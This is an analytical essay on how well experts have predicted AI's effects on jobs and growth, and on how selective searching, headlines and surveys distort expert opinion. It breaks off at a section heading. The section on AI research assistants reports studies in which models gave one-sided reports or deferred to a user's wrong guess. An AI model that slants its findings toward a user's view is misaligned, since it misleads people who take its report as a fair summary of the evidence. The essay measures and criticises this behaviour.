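Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned in mid-2025 that many jobs would disappear completely, according to Wallstreetcn. In May 2026 he told a conference in Sydney that he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by then, and that he was "delighted to be wrong" (eWeek's *Sam Altman Pushes Back on AI ‘Jobs Apocalypse’ Predictions*). He now thinks a global "jobs apocalypse" is unlikely (Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to 'Jobs Apocalypse'*, 2026).

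Altman never said how many jobs he expected to be lost by 2026, so nobody else can measure how wrong he was. He may be conceding too much, since fewer young people now work in jobs exposed to AI, whether or not AI is the cause.

Jamie Dimon, who runs the bank JPMorgan Chase, said in a May 2026 appearance with Amodei that electricity and the internet destroyed jobs too, but that capitalist societies are "very good at recreating jobs". He admitted that this doesn't help a town that has lost its factory, and he supported retraining and help with lost wages. He gave no date or number, so it is hard to say what would prove him wrong. He was slightly more specific in 2023, when he told Bloomberg that the next generation would probably work three and a half days a week, but that prediction can't be checked for decades.

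Daron Acemoglu, one of the sceptics, estimated in late 2024 that AI would be ready to take over or heavily aid only about 5% of jobs over the next decade, according to Transformer. His growth calculation used a similar figure, 4.6%, but as a share of tasks rather than jobs. AI that did 5% of the tasks in every job would affect every worker but might not replace any. Americans already spend 5.2% of their working hours using AI, so whether his estimate proves right by 2034 may depend on what counts as heavy aid.

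Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, predicted in 2025 that by the end of the year no AI system would be able to do more than four of the ten tasks in a bet he had made about AI's abilities. jessicata, a blogger who grades AI predictions every year, marked this correct. One reader objected that Claude Opus 4.5 could probably do a second task (writing a long program without bugs), but the prediction would still be correct with a total of two.

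| Prediction | Made | Comes due | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | March 2025 | September 2025 | Wrong by the deadline |
| Marcus: at most four of ten tasks | 2025 | End of 2025 | Correct |
| Altman: many entry-level jobs gone "by now" | Before May 2026 | No date given | Altman calls it wrong |
| McCrory: AI doesn't noticeably raise unemployment | July 2026 | July 2027 | Open |
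| Amodei: unemployment could reach 10–20% | May 2025 | May 2030 | Open, early end of range missed |
| Amodei: AI disrupts half of entry-level white-collar jobs | January 2026 | January 2031 | Open, no agreed measure |
| Acemoglu: AI takes over or heavily aids 5% of jobs | Late 2024 | Late 2034 | Open |

The date Amodei predicted for code was too early, at least for the industry as a whole. But by January 2026, Axios reported that AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's own products.

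### Hinton and the radiologists

The best-known failed prediction about AI and jobs is from Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. At a Toronto conference in 2016, he said that people should "stop training radiologists now" because AI would obviously outperform them within five years, though he added that it might take ten.

Those ten years have passed, and hospitals have been hiring more radiologists. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. US training programmes offered a record number of places that year. If hospitals had taken Hinton's advice, they would now be very short of radiologists, because training one takes about five years after medical school.

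Hinton told the newspaper that he had been talking only about analysing images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He has a point about images, because software can match radiologists on some narrow tasks. But radiologists also advise other doctors, carry out procedures and take responsibility for the diagnosis, and demand for scans has kept growing. His main mistake seems to have been basing advice about a whole profession on a forecast about one task.

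### What the 2022 tournament got wrong

Public statements are a poor test of how well experts in general predict, because journalists quote the striking ones. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 is a better test, since all its participants had to give numerical forecasts on the same kinds of questions. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers.

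Participants badly underestimated how well AI would do. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
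| Score on MMLU (questions from 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four outcomes were unrelated, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. But the same general progress in language models produced all four, so the forecasting errors are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones.

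The superforecasters did worse than the experts on these AI questions, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all resolved questions. Individual participants were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's.

People in the tournament with good short-term records did not hold distinctive views about the distant future, at least on existential risks. Someone who correctly predicted AI's test scores may therefore deserve more trust about next year's scores but not about the economy of 2050.

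The economic questions haven't been settled yet. Those on labour-force participation in OECD countries and the share of US GDP that comes from software and information services run to 2030. So does a forecast from the institute's newer monthly panel, quoted by jessicata, that the share of work hours in which people use AI will rise from 2% to 18%. The St. Louis Fed's figure for early 2026 is 5.2%, though the two sources may not measure use in the same way.

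### Do experts underestimate AI but overestimate its effects?

The tournament and the case of the radiologists suggest that experts tend to underestimate what AI will be able to do and overestimate how quickly it will change the economy. Altman said something similar in Sydney, where, according to the website Solakuti, he called the technological predictions from around ChatGPT's launch "roughly right" and those about society and the economy "pretty wrong".

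The evidence for the first half is mixed. Besides the tournament, one example is Martin Hairer, who thought in February 2026 that mathematics was fairly safe from AI. But jessicata graded eleven predictions about 2025, and by my reading of those grades, eight overestimated AI and only one underestimated it, so the tournament and Hairer's example would be the wrong basis for a general rule.

As jessicata acknowledges, the selection matters here because people who make bold predictions about the near future tend to expect a lot from AI.

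According to Axios, Amodei's prediction about code came true at Anthropic within months of its deadline, so at least one of the overestimates was only early. Bold predictions about 2026 have done better. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, said in 2025 that world-class AI mathematicians were likely within a year, and the AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser expected models to work alone for a full day by mid-2026. Both were roughly right, give or take some months.

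There are about five cases for the second half:

- Hinton's advice about radiologists.
- Altman's expectation about entry-level jobs.
- A claim by a popular social media account in 2025 that an AI agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs after six more months of improvement.
- A warning from Larry Fink, head of the investment firm BlackRock, that 2026 graduates could face their highest unemployment in years. Fairlie and Wu found no such jump that summer.
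- The forecasts for METR's first trial, in which economists and AI experts expected a large time saving and programmers slowed down.

Frey and Osborne's 47% doesn't belong on the list, since it wasn't a forecast of job losses.

Five cases are too few to support a general rule, especially since people remember failed warnings better than dull forecasts that came true. Executives and AI enthusiasts, rather than economists, made most of the premature predictions about jobs. Economists generally expected small effects and have so far been right about that, but those who have underestimated AI's abilities could also be underestimating its later effects on the economy.

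The tournament's participants came closest to making both mistakes. They underestimated AI's test scores but overestimated progress in green technology, which has to be built and paid for. Superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million. These results fit the idea that deployment is slower than people expect, but hydrogen plants are a poor guide to how quickly software spreads when anyone can use it through a browser.

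### What forecasters know and what they gain

AI company leaders see models months before the public does, and they profit from attention. CNN called Amodei a salesman with an interest in making his product seem inevitable, and noted that his warning came days after Anthropic released a major new model. *The AI Jobpocalypse Isn't Nigh* (Scherer, 2026) argues that Anthropic needs extraordinary revenue growth to cover nearly $1 trillion of spending commitments. The company's share filing valued the world's knowledge work at more than $40 trillion a year. Scherer infers from this that Anthropic thinks AI can do virtually all of that work, though the quoted passage is about making knowledge workers more productive.

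When accused of hype, Amodei asks what happens if the warnings are right. He has also proposed a tax of perhaps 3% on the revenue AI companies earn each time someone uses a model, and he pointed out that this would cost him money.

Commercial interests can explain his softer tone just as easily. Wallstreetcn suggests that executives became more optimistic partly because they were preparing to sell shares and the public was turning against AI, though it also mentions the calm employment figures. Lichtenberg thinks Amodei may have changed his mind or may have found optimism more useful. If commercial interests can explain both the warnings and the later optimism, they can't be used to judge which is right.

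Banks also have an interest in AI, because they earn fees from financing the boom and advising clients on it. Dimon made his remarks at an Anthropic event for the financial industry. But banks also employ economists who follow the labour market closely, and they may lose clients if a bad forecast costs those clients money. Academics such as Acemoglu have less money at stake, but they have publicly defended particular numbers and would be embarrassed to be wrong by a factor of ten. They also know how long earlier technologies took to spread, which executives tend to overlook. Writers who criticise the industry often depend on subscribers who enjoy the criticism.

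A prediction is weaker evidence when the speaker stands to gain from making it, but that doesn't make the opposite more likely. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance of mass unemployment. A neutral expert would warn of it 90% of the time if it were coming and 10% of the time if it weren't. That warning should raise the listener's estimate to 50%. An executive who likes attention might give the same warning 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it weren't, which should raise the estimate to only about 14%. If the executive would give the warning either way, the estimate should stay at 10%.

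How much checking a claim needs depends on what the speaker can know. When Amodei says what AI will be able to do in six months, he may have seen an early version, and outsiders can test the claim once the model is released. He has no such advantage in forecasting unemployment, which also depends on employers, customers and interest rates. McCrory works for the same company and has access to its usage data, yet he expects little change over the next year. Their shared employer can't explain why they differ, so readers have to look at their evidence and the periods their forecasts cover.

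## How selective searching finds support for any view

Published forecasts of AI's economic effects differ so much that a person's search terms can determine which experts they read. Someone who searches for "AI job losses" may find Amodei's warning and never see McCrory's calmer forecast, although both men work for Anthropic. People can search selectively without being dishonest, and they may not notice they are doing it.

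### Search terms that presume an answer

*The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 participants. Leung and Urminsky call a search term directionally narrow if it leans towards one answer, as "caffeine health risks" does. In one study, 768 people rated their beliefs and wrote the Google search they would use to learn more. An assistant who didn't know the hypothesis rated which way each search leaned. The share of narrow searches ranged from 9% for future crime rates to 34% for the economic impact of coronavirus.

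People's beliefs weakly predicted the slant of their searches. The correlation was between 0.13 and 0.24 on the six topics in that study, and 0.34 when people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Beliefs therefore accounted for only about 2% to 12% of the variation in how people worded their searches. In the four studies that asked, only 5% to 11% of people said they were deliberately looking for confirmation.

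The wording had a much larger effect on what people believed afterwards. Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned 1,658 people to one of two opposite Google searches, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad". The two groups would have started with similar beliefs on average, but after searching they differed on all six topics, by between 0.29 standard deviations (crime rates) and 1.39 (nuclear energy). If opinions follow a bell curve, the average person who searched for "nuclear energy is good" was more positive about it than about 92% of those who searched for "nuclear energy is bad". The equivalent figure for crime rates is 61%.

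The search results, rather than the wording of the searches, seem to have caused these gaps. When another 251 people saw identical results under different search terms, their beliefs didn't differ.

ChatGPT had a similar effect. In a study of 774 people, those who read its answers to opposite questions about gas prices, crime or nuclear energy ended up with views about half a standard deviation apart, even though the answers also mentioned the other side. The study used GPT-3.5, which is now very old, and people couldn't ask it anything else.

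These experiments probably overstate the effect of search wording in ordinary life, where most people don't use such slanted terms. A study of 751 people comes closer to ordinary searching. Two people whose beliefs about caffeine were one point apart before searching were still 0.64 points apart after using their own search terms, and would be 0.55 points apart if everyone used a balanced one. The slant of people's own terms accounted for only about 0.045 of the 0.64. So for a single search about caffeine, wording is a minor reason why people keep their beliefs.

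Leung and Urminsky also tested ways to reduce the effect. A second search didn't help. People's final beliefs correlated with their original ones at 0.73 after two searches and 0.58 after one, though with only 130 participants the difference could be chance. Asking people beforehand to imagine the results of the opposite search did help, cutting the gap between the "benefits" and "risks" groups from 1.67 points to 0.87 on a seven-point scale.

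Broader results also changed people's beliefs. In one study, 793 people asked a chatbot how age affects mental abilities. Those who got a balanced answer with several perspectives became more positive about ageing than those who got only the most relevant answer, and they found their answer just as useful.

But these studies measured whether beliefs changed, not whether they became more accurate. A page that quotes one economist who expects 2.5% growth and another who expects 30% shows a broad range of views, but it badly misrepresents economists if nearly all of them expect about 2.5%.

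None of the studies was about AI and jobs. The nearest topics were future gas prices and future crime rates, which also involve forecasts, and their effects on Google were moderate (0.54 and 0.29). Leung and Urminsky expect little effect where people hold strong views or where search results are balanced whatever the query. The search engine may matter too. *The Role of Search Engines in the Amplification and Suppression of LGBTIQ+ Polarization* (2025) reports that slanted queries consistently changed the political leaning of results on Mojeek and Yandex, but had much less effect on Google and Bing. Search words seem likely to matter for AI and jobs, since every side has plenty of respectable material, but that is a guess.

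### AI research assistants and the framing of questions

Many people now leave the searching to an AI research assistant, which runs a series of searches and writes a report with citations. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested several of these systems on 168 debate questions in August 2025. Between 55% and 95% of the research tools' answers were one-sided, meaning they didn't include points both for and against.

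OpenAI's GPT-5 Deep Research argued for a ban on bottled water when asked why we should ban it, but when asked why we should not, it argued against a ban, citing lost jobs and the need for clean water in emergencies. This is partly due to the user's wording, since someone who asks why we should ban something has asked for reasons in favour. But the user gets what looks like a research report, with citations, and may take it for a summary of all the evidence.

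Newer models vary widely in how easily a user's opinion sways them. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) tested ten models on factual questions that they had to answer by searching small collections of fictional documents. In some runs, the user added a wrong guess, said they were unsure and asked the model to check. The guess cut accuracy by 43.5 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 42 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and between 15 and 34 points for four other models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss.

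The two OpenAI models mostly went wrong at the search stage. When the question included a wrong guess, Luna's searches were 55.5 percentage points less likely to bring up any evidence against it. Luna tended to put the guessed name in its queries, and a keyword search for a name returns documents that mention it. People have much the same problem when they use narrow search terms. MiniMax M2.5 often opened evidence against the guess but still went along with the user.

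Xiao and Yu also told the models to look for evidence against their leading answer. This raised GLM-5's accuracy by 30 points but lowered MiniMax's by 10.5. The documents in their study were only a sentence or two long, and every question had a correct answer. A question about unemployment in 2035 has no answer to check yet, so a slanted search would be harder to catch.

*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Wang and colleagues that models give in more to a user's own opinion than to the same opinion attributed to someone else. Someone who writes "I think AI will wipe out office jobs, what do economists expect?" therefore probably runs a greater risk of getting an answer slanted toward that view than someone who only asks what economists expect.

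Even a neutral question can produce a slanted report if the first documents lean one way. In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 200 medical review questions and changed only the order of the available studies. They scored each study from −1 (against a claim) to 1 (for it). Putting supporting studies first instead of opposing ones changed the average score of the studies the agents read by about 0.24. An agent's early reading affects what it looks for next and when it stops.

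Checking the citations wouldn't reveal this, because the agent could describe each cited study accurately even if the studies it never opened support the opposite view. The models in this experiment were fairly small and ran only four rounds of searching, so stronger assistants that read more may be less sensitive to order.

The choice of sources can also change the tone of a review. In *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026), researchers compared two AI-assisted reviews of a topic they knew well. The one based on papers AI chose was mainstream and politically neutral, while the one based on papers people chose was critical and paid attention to power. Nobody had asked for either tone. This was a single informal comparison, but a similar difference could easily arise between a review of AI's effects based on growth models and one based on employment records.

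### The odds of finding a supporter

Someone who looks at enough experts can easily find quotes to support even an unpopular view. Suppose 10% of experts hold a view and a search reaches 30 experts, independently of each other. The chance that none of them holds the view is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so the search finds at least one supporter 96% of the time. The chances of finding exactly one and exactly two are 14% and 23%, so the chance of finding at least three is 59%.

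| Share of experts who hold the view | At least 1 supporter among 30 | At least 3 among 30 | At least 1 among 100 | At least 3 among 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 45% | 2% | 87% | 32% |
| 5% | 79% | 19% | 99% | 88% |
| 10% | 96% | 59% | Over 99.9% | 99.8% |

A share of 10% is realistic, since 9% of the confidence-weighted answers in the Clark Center's May poll agreed that AI will substantially raise unemployment. Experts aren't fully independent, because many work together or use the same methods. If 30 names amount to only ten separate opinions, the chance of finding a supporter falls to 65%. But people also don't pick experts at random. A search for "economists warn AI unemployment" turns up mostly supporters, so the true odds could well be higher than those in the table.

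How much a reader should learn from such quotes depends on how the writer found them. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

**New odds = old odds × (chance of seeing the quotes if the view is common ÷ chance of seeing them if it is rare)**

Suppose a reader thinks a view is equally likely to be common (half of experts hold it) or rare (10% do). An article then quotes three experts who hold it:

| How the writer found the three experts | Chance if the view is common | Chance if it is rare | New probability that it is common |
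|---|---|---|---|
| Picked three at random, and all three held it | 12.5% | 0.1% | 99% |
| Looked at 30 and quoted three supporters | Almost 100% | 59% | 63% |
| Looked at 100 and quoted three supporters | Almost 100% | 99.8% | 50% |

The same three quotes can be nearly conclusive or nearly worthless, depending on how many experts the writer looked at. If the writer looked at 100, three supporters would almost certainly have turned up whether the view was common or rare, so the reader should still consider the two equally likely. The quotes become less informative as the writer does more research, though most readers would assume the opposite.

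Readers who treat selected evidence as a fair sample will become too confident. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, proved this for a perfectly rational person who tells a chatbot their theory and gets back examples chosen to fit it. Each person grows surer of their first guess as the confirming examples accumulate, but on average across many such people, beliefs get no closer to the truth.

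They also tested the idea on 557 people, who used a chatbot to help them guess the rule behind the sequence 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers are even. Someone who guessed "numbers that go up by two" might get 8, 10, 12 from the chatbot, which fits both that guess and the real rule. With an ordinary version of GPT-5.1, 5.9% of people found the rule. When the chatbot gave random sequences of even numbers, 29.5% did. When it gave sequences chosen to contradict people's guesses, 14.1% did, so in this task a random sample worked better than deliberately looking for counterevidence.

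### What a reader can infer from silence

A suspicious reader could try to correct for selection by assuming that whatever a writer leaves out is unfavourable. In 1981 the economist Paul Milgrom showed that this works perfectly under certain conditions.

Suppose a seller knows a product's quality on a scale from 1 to 10 and can prove it to buyers. If buyers assume that a silent seller's product is average, at 5.5, every seller with a 6 or better will show the proof. Buyers then realise that silence means 5 or less, which averages 3, so sellers with a 4 or a 5 show theirs as well. The same reasoning leads sellers with a 3, and then those with a 2, to show theirs. Only sellers with a 1 have nothing to gain from showing proof, so buyers are right to assume that a silent seller's product is a 1.

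Readers could do the same with expert quotes if they knew how many experts the writer could have cited. A sceptical reader who knows that a writer asked 30 economists and quoted three supporters can count the other 27 as opposed or at least unconvinced.

But readers almost never know how many experts a writer considered. Three supporters could be three out of five or three out of 100, and a writer who asked only five can't easily prove that there weren't 95 others. Ronald Dye, who studies accounting, showed in 1985 that Milgrom's result doesn't hold in a similar situation. If investors aren't sure whether a company's managers have any news, managers with bad news can keep quiet and pass for managers with no news. In the same way, a writer who found dozens of critics and left them out looks just like one who never came across any. A reader who assumes the worst about both would be unfair to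 the second writer and might dismiss a good article.

Selection can also mislead people when every piece of evidence is genuine. The philosophers of science James Weatherall, Cailin O'Connor and Justin Bruner modelled this in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, inspired by the tobacco industry's use of real research to cast doubt on the dangers of smoking. In the model, scientists test whether a new treatment is better than an old one and share their results. Policymakers run no tests, but hear from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, who passes on only the real results that happen to favour the worse treatment. The scientists can come to agree on the truth while the policymakers become confident of the opposite.

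Selective searching works best when studies are small, because small studies give misleading results more often. Suppose an old treatment works half the time and a new one works 60% of the time. A study that tries the new one on ten patients has about a 17% chance of finding that it works for fewer than half of them. With 100 patients, the chance is under 2%. A propagandist with 100 studies to choose from could expect about 17 misleading ones if each study had ten patients, but only one or two if each had 100.

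A selective reader can find support for many different views in research on AI's economic effects. METR's first trial had only 16 programmers, and estimates of AI's effect on employment can change direction depending on which model rated the occupations. People who share only the studies that surprise or please them have much the same effect as a propagandist. In one way the situation is worse than in the model of scientists comparing treatments. Further testing eventually shows those scientists which treatment is better, but no test run today can settle what unemployment will be in 2035.

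### Three accurate cases for incompatible views

A few sentences are enough to make a respectable case for each main position. The evidence in the three arguments below is accurate, and only their opening claims go beyond it.

> AI will barely change the economy. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate, calculates that it will raise US productivity by at most 0.71% over ten years, and the Penn Wharton Budget Model puts the gain by 2035 at just 1.5%. In a randomised trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI. The share of Americans working in jobs exposed to AI hardly changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The median economist expects growth of 2.5% a year in the late 2040s, about the same as in recent years.

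This leaves out the age of the evidence. Acemoglu relied on trials of chatbots from 2023 or earlier, and METR thinks newer tools do save programmers time. The two productivity forecasts also aren't independent, because both take their adoption rate from the same study of image software. The economists' forecast of 2.5% is higher than most official ones, perhaps because they expect AI to add several times as much growth as Acemoglu does. A small change in the overall mix of jobs can also hide a large change among young workers.

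> AI is about to cause mass unemployment. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has warned that it could push the unemployment rate to 10–20% within five years. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase says AI "will eliminate jobs", and Sam Altman of OpenAI has predicted that "whole classes of jobs" will disappear. A Goldman Sachs economist expects AI to displace 15 million American workers. Employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI has already fallen by about 11% since ChatGPT came out.

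Karger and colleagues quote the remarks by Dimon and Altman as examples of prominent warnings. But both men have since sounded calmer, and Amodei never gave a probability. Goldman Sachs expects the 15 million job losses to be spread out enough that unemployment rises by less than one percentage point in any year. Young people's employment did fall in the payroll data, but economists dispute the cause, and in Denmark the fall was no worse at workplaces that encouraged AI use.

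> Economic growth is about to explode. In Epoch AI's GATE model, the world economy is growing by 30% a year by 2035, and Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh calculate growth of 18% a year once machines can do all work. In a simulation by Jones and Tonetti, US growth approaches 10% in 2040 and becomes infinite before 2060. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of explosive growth by 2100 at about 50% if AI can broadly replace human labour. The mathematicians Etingof and Gerovitch report that language models can produce a decent new result within an hour, with little or no human help.

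This argument mostly leaves out what the modellers believe. Erdil led the work on GATE but doesn't forecast 30% growth within ten years. Jones and Tonetti ran a second simulation in which growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and they expect a result between their two simulations. The 50% estimate, which Karger and colleagues cite in their review of earlier work, also implies a 50% chance that explosive growth won't happen this century even if AI can replace most workers. Erdil and Besiroglu both worked on GATE too, so the argument counts some of the same people twice. AI's skill at mathematics is also weak evidence of how soon machines will care for patients or rewire houses.

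A fact-checker who looked up every figure would pass all three arguments. Checking the sources' reputations wouldn't help much either, because several can support more than one side. The slower simulation by Jones and Tonetti would fit well in the first argument, and Goldman Sachs's unemployment forecast could be used against the second. AI can't both barely change the economy and make it grow explosively, yet anyone can assemble a case for either outcome today. By Bayes' rule, the existence of such a case is therefore almost no evidence that it is right.

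### Four headlines about one survey

Selection can also happen within a single source. Two articles about the survey that Karger and colleagues published in spring 2026 gave different impressions of the same responses. HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force* presented the survey to human-resources managers as a warning from economists. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* (2026) sounded reassuring to financial advisers, though the words "at least not yet" followed the headline.

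The 10 million figure is the gap between economists' median forecasts of labour-force participation in 2050 under rapid and slow AI progress, converted into people. On average, economists gave rapid progress only a 14% chance. Karger and colleagues caution that a world with rapid AI progress would probably differ from one with slow progress in other ways, so AI may not account for the whole gap.

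The researchers didn't ask any economist in the survey how many jobs AI would eliminate. They calculated the number from two medians, so "economists warn" is an overstatement. HCAMag explains the rapid scenario and the 2050 date in the article but leaves both out of the headline. The article also attributes the 14% to the median economist, but 14% is the average and the median was 10%.

The same method gives a much smaller number when applied to the economists' overall forecast. They expected participation of 58.3% in 2050, which is 0.9 points, or about 2.4 million people, below the forecast for slow progress. That figure is also open to dispute. The Congressional Budget Office projects participation of about 62.1%, which is about 10 million people more than the economists' overall forecast. A reader could therefore reach 10 million without assuming rapid progress, but only by attributing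 the whole difference between the two forecasts to AI, when part of it may come from ageing or other causes.

InvestmentNews based its headline on the overall forecast of 2.5% growth, which is the better guide to what economists expect. But "at least not yet" suggests that they expect a transformation later, when their median forecast for the late 2040s is also 2.5%. The headline also leaves out how unsure they are about the effects of rapid progress. In that scenario, the typical economist's 80% range for growth in the late 2040s ran from 1.0% to 7.0%, and the range for participation in 2050 ran from 45.5% to 61%.

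Two other outlets chose different headlines. Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* told investors that both the optimists and the pessimists were wrong. Chivers (2026) put both the large gains and the job losses in the headline, *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI*, and mentioned only in the text that the biggest changes belong to the fastest scenarios. A reader who saw all four headlines could easily count them as four pieces of evidence, two about job losses and two about a fairly calm future.

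The articles are much more alike than their headlines. HCAMag and InvestmentNews printed the same chart of falling participation, titled "The Participation Cliff". Both report the 2.5% growth forecast and the 10 million figure, but someone who only skims a page of search results will see one or the other, depending on what they searched for.

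## Ways of collecting expert opinion that limit selection

Three supporting quotes are weak evidence if readers don't know how many experts the writer looked at. Researchers in many fields address this by deciding how to search before they know the results, then reporting everything they find. This makes it harder to pick a favourite answer, but researchers still have to choose what to count and how to summarise it, and those choices can matter as much as the search.

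### Systematic reviews and the minimum wage

In a systematic review, researchers write down their question, search terms and rules for which studies count before they search. They then report how many studies they found, how many they left out and why, so readers who disagree with a rule can see what difference it made.

In *Myth or Measurement*, Neumark and Shirley (2021) reviewed research on an older question about jobs, whether raising the minimum wage reduces employment. They collected 70 papers on the US published since 1992, starting from the lists in two earlier surveys and adding papers from 40 pages of Google Scholar results. To avoid choosing the estimates themselves, they emailed the authors for 57 papers to ask which number best captured their conclusion, and 48 replied. Neumark or Shirley had written or co-written 11 of the remaining 13 papers. About 79% of the estimates were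 negative, and 54% were both negative and statistically significant at the 10% level. In the median estimate, a 10% higher minimum wage reduces a group's employment by about 1.2%. Neumark and Shirley concluded that the research points strongly towards job losses.

Dube and Zipperer (2024), in *Own-Wage Elasticity*, reviewed 88 minimum wage studies from the US, Canada and Europe and concluded that the effect on jobs is fairly modest. Zipperer's summary for a think tank was titled *Most minimum wage studies have found little or no job loss*.

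These conclusions are more compatible than they sound, because the two teams mostly measured different things. Suppose a 10% increase in the minimum wage reduces a group's employment by 0.5%. The group's members still earn more in total if their average pay rises by 4%, but less if it rises by only 0.4%. Neumark and Shirley mainly used the change in employment for a given change in the minimum wage, which is the same in both cases. Dube and Zipperer divide the change in employment by the change in the group's average pay, which gives −0.125 in the first case and −1.25 in the second. Their median estimate is −0.13, so job losses cancel about 13% of what low-wage workers would otherwise have gained. Most estimates can therefore be both negative and small, though Dube and Zipperer count anything up to −0.4 as small, which means a loss of up to 40% of the potential gain.

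The teams also read fewer of the same studies than one might expect. Dube and Zipperer compared the published US studies in the two reviews and found 89 altogether, of which only 36 were in both. On those 36, the teams agreed 33 times about whether the effect was positive or negative. Nearly all of the difference came from the other 53:

| Published US studies | Number | Share with a positive effect on jobs |
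|---|---|---|
| In both reviews | 36 | 36% |
| Only in Dube and Zipperer | 20 | 50% |
| Only in Neumark and Shirley | 33 | 15% |

Of the 33 studies that Dube and Zipperer left out, 31 had no usable estimate of the effect on wages. Requiring one is sensible, since a study that can't show that pay rose may not be measuring the effect of a minimum wage. But the rule happens to remove a group of studies that mostly found job losses. A writer who left those studies out without stating a rule would look biased, but readers of the two reviews can see the rule and its effect and decide whether to accept it.

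No rule about which studies to include can correct a mistake inside a study. Dube and coauthors studied 138 state minimum-wage increases and found almost no effect on employment. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez (2026), in *Modern Difference-in-Differences, Same Old Answer*, used the same data and the same basic method and found significant job losses. One reason for the difference is that the original study divided the number of jobs by the state's current population, and that ratio doesn't change if jobs and population both fall by 1%. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez found the losses when they held population fixed.

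It isn't obvious who is right. City Journal's *Minimum Wage Defenders Proven Wrong?* (2026) explains that dividing by current population is fairer if people leave a state for unrelated reasons, but hides part of the effect if they leave because the minimum wage reduced their chances of work. The payroll study of young workers and AI has a similar problem, because adjusting for education halves the gap. A review of AI and jobs that took one preferred number from each study would hide the choice of whether to adjust.

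For AI, a review also has to be updated as the technology changes. Dube and Zipperer's online list, the *Minimum Wage Own-Wage Elasticity Repository* (2025), had grown to 97 studies by September 2025. A similar list for AI would need a column showing which models each study tested, so that readers could set aside studies of old models.

### Sampling a defined group of experts

Reviews cover published studies, but many experts have opinions they never publish. To learn what those experts think, a researcher can define a pool, such as everyone who has published in certain journals, and ask all of them or a random sample.

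The minimum wage again shows why this matters. Neumark and Shirley report that scores of economists, including Acemoglu and two other past or future Nobel laureates, signed a letter in 2019 stating that modest increases had had little or no negative effect on employment. When the Chicago panel of prominent economists was asked about a $15 minimum wage in 2015, its answers centred on "uncertain". In Neumark and Shirley's review, the published estimates of the effect on employment are mostly negative. The letter, the panel and the review covered slightly different questions, but a reader who saw only one of them would get a quite different idea of what economists think depending on which it was. The letter is the weakest guide because its signers chose themselves. July's open letter about AI is a weak guide for the same reason, even though Görgen (2026), in *The World Must Decide How to Govern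 AI*, counts 16 Nobel laureates among its more than 200 signatories.

The choice of which experts to include can largely determine the result. At the Stanford seminar described in *Why Economists and AI Experts Disagree About the Future*, Besiroglu cited a survey of leading growth economists, most of whom were 90% confident that world growth over the coming century would average between 1% and 4% a year. He contrasted them with AI experts such as Paul Christiano, who gives a 40% chance that by 2040 someone will have built a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures most of a star's energy. Much of the apparent gap between the professions came from comparing surveyed economists with individual AI experts known for striking views. When Karger and colleagues surveyed 52 AI experts, the median forecast for US growth in the late 2040s was 3%.

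Even with a well-defined pool, the people who reply may differ from those who don't. Suppose 100 of 1,000 economists expect mass unemployment. If 30% of them answer a survey but only 10% of the other 900 do, 30 of the 120 replies will predict mass unemployment. The survey result will be 25%, although the true share is 10%. Inviting more economists wouldn't help, because the two groups would still reply at different rates.

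A survey's response rate limits how far its results can be from the views of everyone invited. If 60% of a pool reply and 10% of those hold a view, the share of the whole pool who hold it is between 6% and 46%. In the Chicago panel's poll on AI and jobs, 41 of 45 members answered, so the other four could have moved an unweighted share by less than nine points. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, only 3% responded, so almost any share is consistent with the replies, and readers have to judge whether the people who took part were unusual. The Chicago panel is still open to selection, because its organisers chose the 45 members.

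### Combining the forecasts

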